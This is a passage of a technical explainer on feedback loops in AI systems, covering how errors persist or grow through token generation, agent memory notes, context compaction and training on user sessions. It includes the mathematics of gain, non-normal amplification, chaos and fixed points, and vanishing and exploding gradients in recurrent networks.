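# Feedback loops and memory in AI systems: when recurrence amplifies errors and when it stabilises behaviour

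## Where AI systems feed their own output back into themselves

An AI system has a feedback loop when its own state or output becomes part of its later input. A chatbot generates each word of an answer based partly on the words it has already produced. A coding assistant may keep notes on a project and use them in later sessions. Some companies train new versions of a model on conversations with earlier versions. These loops let a system retain information and build on earlier results, but they also feed its mistakes back into it. An error may fade within a few passes, persist unchanged, grow, or become permanent, depending largely on how engineers built the loop.

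### Networks, tokens and state

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, called weights, which can number in the billions or trillions. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers according to its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists, called hidden states, hold the network's partial results. Engineers set the weights by training. In each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the gap. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports training its base model for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

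A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network's first layer turns each token into a vector, and its last layer turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. A program then uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The context is the text the model can read when it predicts that token, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file reader or a terminal, reads the results and acts again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

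State is whatever a system carries from one step to the next that, together with new input, determines what it does. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes this as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $x_t$ is the new input. In a recurrent network, the state is a hidden vector. For a language model in use, it is the context and the intermediate results that the software keeps for it. An agent may also have a memory store, which holds records outside the weights and context that the agent writes and later reads. During training, the weights are also a state, since each step starts from the values the previous step produced. People call all of these "memory", but they differ greatly in how long an error lasts and how easily anyone can find it.

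### Why a transformer without recurrence still runs in a loop

Before 2017, the leading models for text were recurrent. They computed the hidden state at each position from the previous hidden state and the new token, so they had to process positions one at a time. Vaswani and colleagues removed this dependence with the transformer, which relies on attention, an operation that combines information directly from different positions and weights it by relevance. In the part of the network that generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. During training the whole text already exists, so the model can process all positions in parallel.

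Inside such a network, information moves from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, never from a higher layer back to a lower one. The feedback happens outside the layers, when the model generates text. A program samples a token from the probabilities produced at the highest layer and appends it to the context, and the model takes it in at the lowest layer on the next step. Vaswani and colleagues call the model auto-regressive, "consuming the previously generated symbols as additional input". *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) adds that appending a token leaves the representations of the older tokens unchanged, which is why software can store and reuse them. Therefore, if the network misinterprets an early word, later positions can outweigh that interpretation but cannot revise it.

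A token of text carries much less information than a hidden state. In the English–German model of 2017, each token was one choice out of about 37,000, or some 15 bits, while the vector used to predict it contained 512 numbers. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) illustrates the loss with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A system that passes on its last two numbers can continue with a single addition, but one that passes on only whether the latest number exceeds 1000 has to start again from the beginning. According to the paper, written step-by-step reasoning helps because the model puts its intermediate results into the text, which then serves roughly the same function as the missing hidden state.

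A transformer that doesn't write down intermediate results eventually runs out of layers for updating a state, because each update needs the previous state as input and so has to happen at least one layer higher up. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man with a fishing pole who drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier Google model, recommended footwear for a river bank, but when asked about cash machines, it answered that the bank very likely had one. Mozer and colleagues favour the explanation that the network settles on the river bank only in its deeper layers, and the shallow layers of later tokens cannot use the result. Writing the interpretation down would make it available to those layers, but they call this a "cop out" for an inference that people make without noticing.

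Writing something down also does not guarantee that it will affect what follows. In another of their examples, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 picked 42 as its secret number in a guessing game, wrote that down, and then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. Developers may since have trained this failure away, but it shows that a loop through text can fail either when the model writes something down or when it later uses what it wrote.

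### Five loops and their timescales

The loops differ most usefully in what comes back and how soon.

| Loop | What comes back | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state along a sequence | A vector of fixed size, updated at every position | One token |
| Hidden state through the same layers | The partial result for the current token | Part of the computation of one token |
| Generated text in the context | Every token the model has written | One token, with effects that can last for the whole context |
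| Notes and summaries | A shorter text, written by the model about its own work | Minutes to hours for a summary, days or weeks for a note |
| Training on the model's own predictions | Changed weights | Hours at the fastest, months between many releases |

Current models still use both loops through hidden states. Linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less computation, summarises everything read so far in a recurrent state of fixed size. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that mix it with full attention. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model from November 2026, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 sparse-attention layers. In sparse attention, each position draws on at most 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole context. Developers have also released looped models, which pass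 the hidden state through the same layers several times before answering. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token goes through 106 layer applications. Some designs combine the two ideas. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with "thought tokens", extra positions that take the preceding hidden state as input without the model sampling a word in between.

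Repeating layers does not make a transformer fully recurrent. Mozer and colleagues point out that in a model looped only over depth, the state still moves to a deeper layer with every new token, and extra passes only add more depth for it to move through. For long tasks, a looped model therefore needs to feed its output text back in as input as much as any other transformer does.

The fast loops run inside the slow ones. A coding session of 100,000 generated tokens contains 100,000 passes of the text loop, perhaps one or two summaries, and a single saved note. Its transcript might then become a tiny part of one training run. Even a rare error in the fast loops can matter if it is in the context when the agent writes its summary.

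All five loops close inside the system. Wider loops pass through people, as when a recommendation changes what someone likes, which then shapes the next recommendation. Those loops have their own causes and literature, so this section covers people's reactions only where the system records them, such as when an agent saves a user's correction to its notes or a company uses complaints as a training signal.

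### One misread value in all five loops

Suppose a project's configuration file sets `connect_timeout` to 30 seconds and `read_timeout` to 300. A developer asks a coding agent to write a routine that retries failed connections. The agent misreads the connection timeout in the file as 300 seconds.

A recurrent state could attach the 300 to the wrong name because it has to compress the file into a fixed number of values. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested two small hybrids with only one channel, attention or the recurrent state, carried over from the context. With only the recurrent state, the models could not retrieve a single stored value, and they tended to accept "sunlight" as a member of a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state had kept the parts of the words but lost the links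 between them, and attaching the 300 to the wrong name is the same type of error. In a hybrid, the attention layers are the obvious remedy because they can look up the exact tokens in the file. Later input can also displace the wrong association from the state, if the design lets old content decay.

In a looped model, the wrong pairing from one pass becomes input to the next. Whether the next pass corrects or reinforces the error depends on the gain, the factor by which one pass multiplies a small error, and on whether the pass receives the original input again. A 4-billion-parameter looped model from NVIDIA receives the output of its first layers again before each pass. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times. Every pass starts from the output of the first six layers, and according to Raschka, the previous pass adds only a signal scaled by a gate. A later pass can then compare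 the earlier conclusion with the file's tokens.

Suppose an agent misreads a 30-second connection timeout in a file as 300 seconds. It writes "the connection timeout is 300 seconds" and builds a routine that waits five minutes before giving up. The mistake is now in the agent's sentence, the code, a comment and perhaps a test. Reading the file again would expose it, as would a run against the real service, where connections fail after 30 seconds. But a test that the agent derives from its own misreading will pass, and the result enters the context as apparent support. Routine context management can also make the mistake harder to detect. Anthropic describes tool-result clearing, which drops old tool outputs from the context but keeps the record that the call took place. Here, it would delete the file's text and leave the agent's sentence about it.

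After some hours the context fills up and the software compacts it by replacing the conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary, from which the agent continues. The summary now lists "connection timeout: 300 s" as a settled fact. Anthropic warns that compaction can discard details whose importance appears only later, and the 30 in the file is one of those. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a partial safeguard: according to Anthropic, after compaction it re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified, though any file above 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. A short configuration file that someone changed that morning would probably come back, but in a session with many edits, one that nobody had touched for a year would not.

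Before the session ends, the agent turns the misread number into a general rule and saves it for next time: "this service is slow to connect; use 300-second timeouts". Claude Code stores such notes in plain text files for each project and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file into the context at the start of every session (Anthropic, *How Claude remembers your project*). Du's (2026) survey of the field, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the general pattern as a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes, which shapes its later decisions, so that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". With the note in its context, the agent also has less reason to open the configuration file.

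The remedies at this stage are ordinary record-keeping. A developer can open the notes and delete the line. Du recommends that an agent cite specific evidence for each lesson and give a user's statement more weight than its own inference. If a note named the file and line of code, a developer could check it in seconds. But someone has to check the notes. If a developer finds the slow retry routine and corrects only the code, the note remains, and the agent may put the five-minute wait back in the next session.

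Finally, the transcript may be used to train a model. Terms that Anthropic introduced in 2025 allow it to train on the chats and coding sessions of consumer users who give permission, but not on those of commercial customers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* also excludes any conversation that the user deletes from future training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and can ship an updated model as often as every five hours. One transcript among so many hardly changes the weights, so the model would be unlikely to learn the number 300. It is more likely to pick up a habit that many transcripts share, such as relying on a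 note when the file was available.

Cursor runs each new version through a set of evaluations before release, which can catch a general decline in quality. The user's reaction is a more direct check, since an angry follow-up message can count against the behaviour that caused it, but this check can miss errors that surface late. Jackson and colleagues say that most interactions are short and that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, whereas a wrong timeout may cause no trouble until the service has an outage weeks later. Until then, the edit stays in the codebase and nobody complains, and Cursor counts both as signs of improvement. Once training has changed the weights, deleting a line can't fix the error because, as Du notes, information held in weights is hard to locate and remove. The practical repair is further training on examples in which the agent checks the file.

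## The mathematics of an error in a loop

How long a misread timeout survives in a loop depends on what one pass does to an existing error and how much new error the pass adds. The simplest model uses one number for each. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ passes, $a$ the gain and $w$ the new error per pass, then

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + w, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

If each pass multiplies the existing error by $a$ and then adds a new error $w$, an error made $k$ passes ago now contributes $a^k w$. The total error after $t$ passes is therefore $w(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1})$, which equals $w(1-a^t)/(1-a)$, or $tw$ when $a = 1$. With $w = 0.01$, the error after 100 passes is about 0.1 for $a = 0.9$, exactly 1 for $a = 1$, and about 1,378 for $a = 1.1$.

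| Gain | After 10 passes | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 10.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.705 | about 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.159 | about 1,378 | about $2.5 \times 10^{40}$ |

The errors in loops with gains of 0.99 and 1.01 are hard to tell apart after ten passes, but after a thousand, the error in the first loop has levelled off and the error in the second is 21,000 times larger than the first.

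### Gain below, at and above one

Subtracting $e_t$ from both sides gives the change in the error per pass, $(a-1)e_t + w$. When $a$ is below 1, the loop reduces the existing error, which is negative feedback. At $a = 0.9$, it removes a tenth of the error on each pass, and the error stops growing once that tenth equals the new error. When $a$ is above 1, the loop adds to the existing error, which is positive feedback and results in amplification. When $a$ is exactly 1, old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them, which is accumulation.

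Negative feedback can also be too strong. With $a = -1.1$, each pass overcorrects, and the error swings from about −66 after 100 passes to +72 after 101. The loop is therefore stable exactly when $a$ lies between −1 and 1.

New errors accumulate more slowly when their signs are random, because they partly cancel. At a gain of 1, a hundred errors of typical size 0.01 add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, compared with 1 if they all have the same sign.

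Real updates are rarely linear, but the formula still gives an upper bound on the error. Suppose one pass never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$, called the Lipschitz constant, and never adds more than $\epsilon$ of new error. Then the error after $h$ passes is at most $\epsilon(1-L^h)/(1-L)$, or $h\epsilon$ when $L = 1$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this type for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. When $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with $h$, but the actual error may grow more slowly.

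Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured the gain in small world models. They ran each model for 20 passes from pairs of states and divided the final distance between the two states by the initial distance. For videos of moving handwritten digits, the 95th percentile of this ratio averaged 4.96, or roughly 8% growth per pass if the growth was even. They then added a training term that penalised differences between the model's multi-step predictions and the actual outcomes. The ratio fell to 1.01 and the prediction error roughly halved. On a simulated pendulum, the ratio stayed above 1.7 at every setting, but the prediction error after 20 steps was only about 0.0001, so a gain above 1 does little harm over a short run if the new errors are small enough.

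### When the state holds many numbers

A hidden state can hold thousands of numbers, and an error in one can spread to the others. For small errors, the Jacobian matrix $J$ describes this spread. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the new state per unit change in number $j$ of the old one. The error equation becomes $\mathbf{e}_{t+1} \approx J\mathbf{e}_t + \mathbf{w}$, and in a nonlinear system $J$ changes with the state.

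A matrix can stretch errors in one direction and shrink them in another, so it has no single gain. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning, and each eigenvalue is the factor for one of them. The spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, sets the long-run rate of growth or decay. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which one pass can multiply the size of an error. Every error shrinks on every pass if the spectral norm is below 1, but if only the spectral radius is below 1, errors may grow a great deal before they eventually shrink.

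Consider a state of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, whose errors follow

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ y_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

On each pass, $x$ loses 1% of its error and $y$ loses 5%, but $y$ also adds its whole error to $x$. The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.95, so the loop is stable. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette, 2026) gives an exact formula for matrices of this shape. With these numbers, an initial error of 1 in $y$ produces an error of $25(0.99^t - 0.95^t)$ in $x$ after $t$ passes. The error in $x$ is 7.6 after 10 passes, peaks at 13.5 after 40, and falls back below 1, the size of the original error, on pass 321.

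The error grows because its components along the two eigenvectors shrink at different rates. The eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-25, 1)$, which point in almost opposite directions. An error of 1 in $y$ alone is the sum of $(25, 0)$ and $(-25, 1)$, two long vectors that nearly cancel. One shrinks by 1% per pass and the other by 5%, so they soon stop cancelling, and the difference appears in $x$. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not at right angles are called non-normal, and Saiprasad and colleagues list examples of such growth from fluid flow, ecology and neural circuits.

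New errors make this worse. If $y$ receives 0.01 of new error on each pass, it settles at 0.2, but $x$ settles at 20. A single number with a gain of 0.99 would settle at 1 if it received the same new error.

The spectral norm, about 1.59 here, shows that errors can grow, but it overstates how much. Raising it to the 40th power gives a bound above 100 million for 40 passes, while the true peak is 13.5, because the error that one pass stretches most does not then point in the direction that the next pass stretches most. A closer bound multiplies the long-run decay by a factor $\kappa$, which grows as the eigenvectors become closer to parallel. In the example $\kappa$ is about 50, and the bound guarantees that the error returns to its original size by pass 390. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) applies this reasoning to training, where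 the state is the weights. With a spectral radius of 0.99 and $\kappa = 1000$, an error could stay enlarged for about 700 training steps even though every eigenvalue indicated stability.

### Where a loop ends up

So far we have taken the correct path as given and considered only how far the loop deviates from it. It also matters where a loop goes when it runs for a long time on a fixed input.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. If the update is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some $L$ below 1, then Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 guarantees exactly one fixed point, and the loop approaches it from any starting state. With $L = 0.9$, two states that start 1 apart are within 0.01 of each other after 44 passes. The two-number loop above is not a contraction over one pass, but it is over 400 passes taken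 together, so it also has a single fixed point. If the input changes at every step, there may be no fixed point, but two copies of the loop that receive the same inputs still converge to each other.

Without contraction, the state may settle, cycle or wander. A standard example is the update $x_{t+1} = c\,x_t(1-x_t)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. For $c = 2.8$ the state settles at 0.643. For $c = 3.2$ it ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799, which is a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that nearby states approach. For $c = 4$ it almost always wanders without repeating. A fixed point, cycle or wandering pattern that draws in nearby states is called an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes similar variety in looped models, whose hidden states can orbit, drift or cycle instead of coming to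 rest.

When a loop has several attractors, a small error can have a permanent effect even if every attractor is stable. The error fades if the state stays within its basin of attraction, but if the error pushes the state across the basin's boundary, later passes carry the state to a different attractor.

### How far ahead a loop is predictable

The Lyapunov exponent extends the idea of gain to loops whose gain changes from step to step. If two copies of the loop start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart and are $\delta_t$ apart after $t$ passes, the exponent is the long-run value of

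$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

For a constant positive gain $a$, the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is $\ln a$. If the gain varies, $\lambda$ is the average of the logarithms of the gains, which can be negative even when the average gain is above 1. For example, if the gain alternates between 2 and 0.4, the average gain is 1.2, but every two passes multiply an error by 0.8, so $\lambda$ is about −0.11 and errors die out. A positive exponent in a loop whose state stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos.

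The same definition gives a prediction horizon. While the difference is small, it grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error $\Delta$ and solving for the time gives

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)}{\lambda}.$$

For the update with $c = 4$, the exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so errors double per pass on average. If someone knows the starting state to within $10^{-10}$ and can tolerate an error of 0.01, the forecast lasts about 27 passes. Measuring the start a million times more precisely extends the forecast only to about 47 passes, whereas halving the exponent would double the original 27. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) compared the formula with the measured separation of chaotic loops in a small language model and found a median ratio of 0.91.

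The horizon limits forecasts of the exact state, but broader properties can remain predictable. With $c = 4$, nobody can forecast the state on pass 1,000 from an ordinary measurement. It will still lie between 0 and 1, and in the long run a typical trajectory spends half its time below 0.5.

The best-known result on chaos in neural networks concerns random, untrained ones. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) studied a large network in which every unit receives input from every other unit through random connections, and a parameter $g$ scales all the connections together. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, writes the activity $h_i$ of unit $i$ as

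$$\dot h_i = -h_i + g\sum_{j} J_{ij}\tanh(h_j),$$

where $\dot h_i$ is the rate of change and the $J_{ij}$ are random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/N$ for $N$ units. Each unit's activity decays by itself, while the connections feed activity back. In the limit of infinitely many units, all activity dies out when $g$ is below 1 and becomes chaotic when $g$ is above 1. The chaos begins gently, with an exponent of about $(g-1)^2/2$. At $g = 1.1$ this is 0.005, so a difference takes about 200 units of time to grow by a factor of 2.7. Strong feedback can therefore make a network unpredictable in principle long before anyone would notice in practice.

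The threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a simulated network of 1,000 units, Pazó found that the resting state lost its stability at $g = 1.006$ and that chaos began at a somewhat higher value. The threshold also depends on how units respond to input. When the response initially steepened as activity rose, a chaotic attractor and a stable resting state coexisted for $g$ between about 0.87 and 1. At $g = 0.92$, Pazó took a chaotic network and suddenly scaled down its activity. The chaos returned if the variance across units fell to just above 22.9% of its previous value, but the network went silent if the variance fell to just below that level. A network with the same weights could therefore be predictable or chaotic depending on its starting state.

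### Errors that are present or absent

Many errors have no size. An agent either has the right timeout or it doesn't, and the useful numbers are the chance $p$ per step that a correct system makes an error and the recovery rate $r$, the chance per step that a system in error returns to a correct state. If $x_t$ is the probability of being in error at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)x_t + p(1-x_t) = (1-p-r)x_t + p.$$

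This is the scalar loop with gain $1-p-r$ and new error $p$. In the long run, the system spends a share $p/(p+r)$ of its time in error. For $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that share is about 9%, with correct stretches averaging 100 steps and error stretches averaging 10. Halving the error rate or doubling the recovery rate would each lower the share to 4.8%, because it depends only on the ratio $p/r$. With $p = 0.01$ and no recovery, 63% of runs would be in error after 100 steps, and all of them would be eventually. Multiplying per-step success rates to find the chance of a correct long output assumes that there is no recovery.

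Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model on language models that answered the same question again after seeing their previous answer. They used a single round to estimate the chance that a model keeps a right answer and the chance that it fixes a wrong one, then predicted its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and changing the initial accuracy did not change the level the models approached. Self-correction can therefore lower accuracy. A model that keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones ends up at 80%, whether it starts at 60% or 90%.

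Each round in these tests included only the latest answer, so earlier failures could not build up in the context. If failures do build up and make new errors more likely, $p$ rises with the share $x$ of recent steps in error, and the loop reinforces itself. With $p = 0.01 + 0.1x$ and the same recovery rate of 0.1, the long-run share of steps in error rises from 9% to 27%. The system still approaches a single level from any starting point.

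The share of errors can have two stable levels only if $p$ rises more steeply somewhere. Suppose $p$ is 0.01 while fewer than 30% of recent steps were in error, and 0.3 otherwise. The share then tends towards 9% if it starts below the threshold and towards $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ if it starts above. Both levels are stable, so a system with identical settings can stay near either one. More generally, a small rise in the share fades if $(1-x)\,p'(x)$, the extra errors per unit of that rise, is smaller than $p(x) + r$, and grows if it is larger.

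A system stuck at the high error level stays there after the original cause of the errors is gone, unless something brings the share of recent steps in error below 30%. How easily chance alone moves a system between the levels depends on how many steps count as recent. If only the last 20 count, six steps in error reach the threshold, and 59% of ordinary error stretches last at least that long. The threshold rises to 300 steps when the last 1,000 count, and a single stretch almost never lasts that long.

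### A stable loop with a wrong answer

The state a loop returns to need not be correct. Even the scalar loop with a gain of 0.9 settles at an error of 0.1, and it returns to 0.1 after a disturbance.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a much harder case in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped model for solving puzzles. The model solved 55% of a set of very difficult Sudokus. In some of its failures, the hidden state wandered or oscillated. In others, the hidden state settled at a fixed point that produced a wrong grid.

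Ren and Liu started the model from many different hidden states on one puzzle. The states fell into two basins with a clear boundary. The model reached the solution in one or two passes when it started nearer the correct fixed point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many passes or for good. They also counted how often digits repeated within rows, columns and boxes. This count rose slightly along a line from the wrong fixed point to the right one, then dropped to zero. A process that accepted only reductions in this count would therefore stay at the wrong answer, although Ren and Liu don't claim that the model works by minimising it.

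The same model also had the opposite problem of abandoning correct answers. On puzzles with only a row or a single cell missing, it often found the right answer but kept it only about 75% of the time. The training method was based on the assumption that a correct state would remain unchanged, but the training puzzles were all hard, so the model had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data fixed this problem and raised accuracy on the hard set to 59.9%.

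*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) states that in a useful loop of this kind, the right answer should be a fixed point and imperfect states nearby should move towards it. A stable state that gives a wrong answer is a "spurious fixed point". Running the loop for longer does not help a model that has settled at one. Repeating the run does not help the Hierarchical Reasoning Model either, because it always starts from the same state and makes no random choices, so it gives the same wrong answer each time.

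Ren and Liu raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2% by giving the model equivalent versions of each puzzle. They relabelled the digits in nine different ways, ran the model on every version, translated the answers back and took a majority vote among the runs that had finished. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes across ten saved versions of the model raised accuracy to 96.9%. Changing the hidden state directly was less reliable, because most random changes left it incoherent.

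The vote fails if most of the different versions fall into the same wrong basin. For Sudoku, a safer test is a short program that checks the finished grid against the rules and the given digits. This works because the rules and the original puzzle lie outside the loop, where the model's errors cannot change them.

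## Holding a memory and damping errors in recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores information as differences in its hidden state. For example, reading a timeout of 30 seconds leaves it in a different state than reading a timeout of 300 seconds would. An error is also a difference in the state, so a gain below 1 erases both memories and errors, and a gain above 1 amplifies both. For more than thirty years, designers of recurrent networks have looked for updates that keep the useful differences and let the others fade.

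### Gradients that vanish or explode

A basic recurrent network computes its new state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

where $W$, $U$ and $b$ are weights and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The same $W$ acts at every step, so its gradient has one term for each earlier step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it as

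$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial W}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_{k+1}.$$

The last factor in each term of the sum is the direct effect of $W$ on $h_k$, with the previous state held fixed. Each $J_i$ is the Jacobian of one update. The product of these Jacobians describes how a small error in the state at step $k$ affects the state at step $t$. In training, the same product carries the gradient of the loss back from step $t$ to step $k$.

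If the state is a single number with a gain of 0.9 per step, the gradient term from 100 steps ago is multiplied by about 0.00003. The gradient vanishes, so the distant past has almost no influence on the weights, and training fits short-range patterns instead. With a gain of 1.1, the factor is about 13,800. The gradient explodes, and one training step can move the weights far from useful values.

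The slope of tanh is never above 1, so the gradient must vanish if the spectral norm of $W$ is below 1. For the sigmoid, a similar function whose slope never exceeds 1/4, the gradient must vanish if the norm is below 4. With larger weights, the gradient can explode, but it doesn't always, because the slope of tanh approaches zero when a unit is close to −1 or 1.

### Why a reliable memory is hard to learn

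Better weights do not remove the conflict. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, wanted a network that could store information for any length of time, resist noise in its input, and learn to do both in reasonable time. They argued that gradient descent cannot deliver all three over long gaps. For one stored bit, the argument runs as follows:

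1. The state must stay in one of two regions, so that later steps can tell which value the network stored.
2. Noise pushes the state around at every step. To keep the state in its region indefinitely, the update has to pull it back, so each region needs an attractor.
3. The pull resists noise reliably only where the update contracts. Where the norm of the Jacobian is above 1, some nearby states move apart, and a small disturbance can grow until the state crosses into the other basin.
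4. Where the update contracts, every Jacobian has a norm below 1. The product of Jacobians shrinks towards zero as the steps add up, and the gradient from the distant past shrinks with it.

Their smallest example is a single neuron with the update $a_t = w\tanh(a_{t-1}) + x_t$. When $w$ is above 1, the neuron has one positive and one negative attractor, and the sign of $a$ stores the bit. The equation gives these values:

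| Weight $w$ | Largest steady input the stored sign withstands | Gain at the attractor | Gradient factor after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |

A larger weight protects the bit better but weakens the training signal more.

Suppose one part of a network detects an event and another part has to remember it. Before the memory works, the detector's output hardly affects the final error, so the detector gets no useful training signal. Once the memory works robustly, the gradient vanishes on its way back to the detector. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the gradient can instead explode near the boundary between two basins of attraction, where a tiny change in the weights can send the state to the other attractor and greatly change the final state.

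Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the gap between an input and the output that depends on it grows, but they did not conclude that training is impossible. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights, solved all three of their test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. Training on short sequences first also helped, because a network that has learned to hold a bit for ten steps may hold it for a thousand without receiving a gradient over that distance.

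### Gates, clipping, orthogonal weights and echo states

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second state vector $c_t$ that bypasses $W$ and tanh:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors element by element. The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The original cell had no forget gate and a fixed gain of 1, so stored content and its gradient neither shrank nor grew along this path. The forget gate makes the gain adjustable. At a gain of 0.99, a stored value falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps, while at 0.9999 it keeps 99%. A forget gate near 0 erases the value, along with any error in it. When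 the gate is near 1, an error in the cell lasts as long as a correct value would, so the input gate has to keep errors out. The gates also depend on $h_{t-1}$, and gradients can still explode along this second path.

Gradient clipping limits the size of the training step without changing the network's gain. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $\theta$, the training program replaces it with $\theta g/\lVert g\rVert$, which has the same direction and length $\theta$. This prevents an exploding gradient from ruining the weights, but the trained network can still amplify errors when it runs. Clipping also doesn't fix vanishing gradients. Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to report the order of two symbols hidden in a long stream. With clipping alone, training failed on sequences longer than 20 steps. When they added a penalty that kept the backward signal at a roughly constant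 size, the networks succeeded on all lengths up to 200.

Orthogonal weight matrices rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so every direction has a gain of exactly 1 before tanh is applied. The linear part of the update therefore keeps both old information and old errors from fading. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) cites work in which strict orthogonality reduced performance on several tasks, so researchers allowed gains slightly above or below 1.

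Echo state networks take the opposite approach and let both memories and errors fade. Their recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer, so it doesn't need to backpropagate gradients through time. These networks rely on the echo state property, which means that after a while the state depends only on the inputs, not on the initial state. For tanh units, a spectral norm below 1 guarantees this property because it makes the update a contraction. In practice, designers usually choose weights with a spectral radius below 1. The effects of past inputs and of disturbances to the state then both decay exponentially.

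### How much a contracting network can remember

Miller and Hardt worked out what a network loses when its update contracts. They call a recurrent network stable if its update is a contraction with some factor $\lambda$ below 1, whatever the input. They compared such a network with a truncated version that starts from zero and reads only the last $k$ inputs. The two states differ by at most $\epsilon$ if

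$$k \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(M/((1-\lambda)\epsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\lambda)},$$

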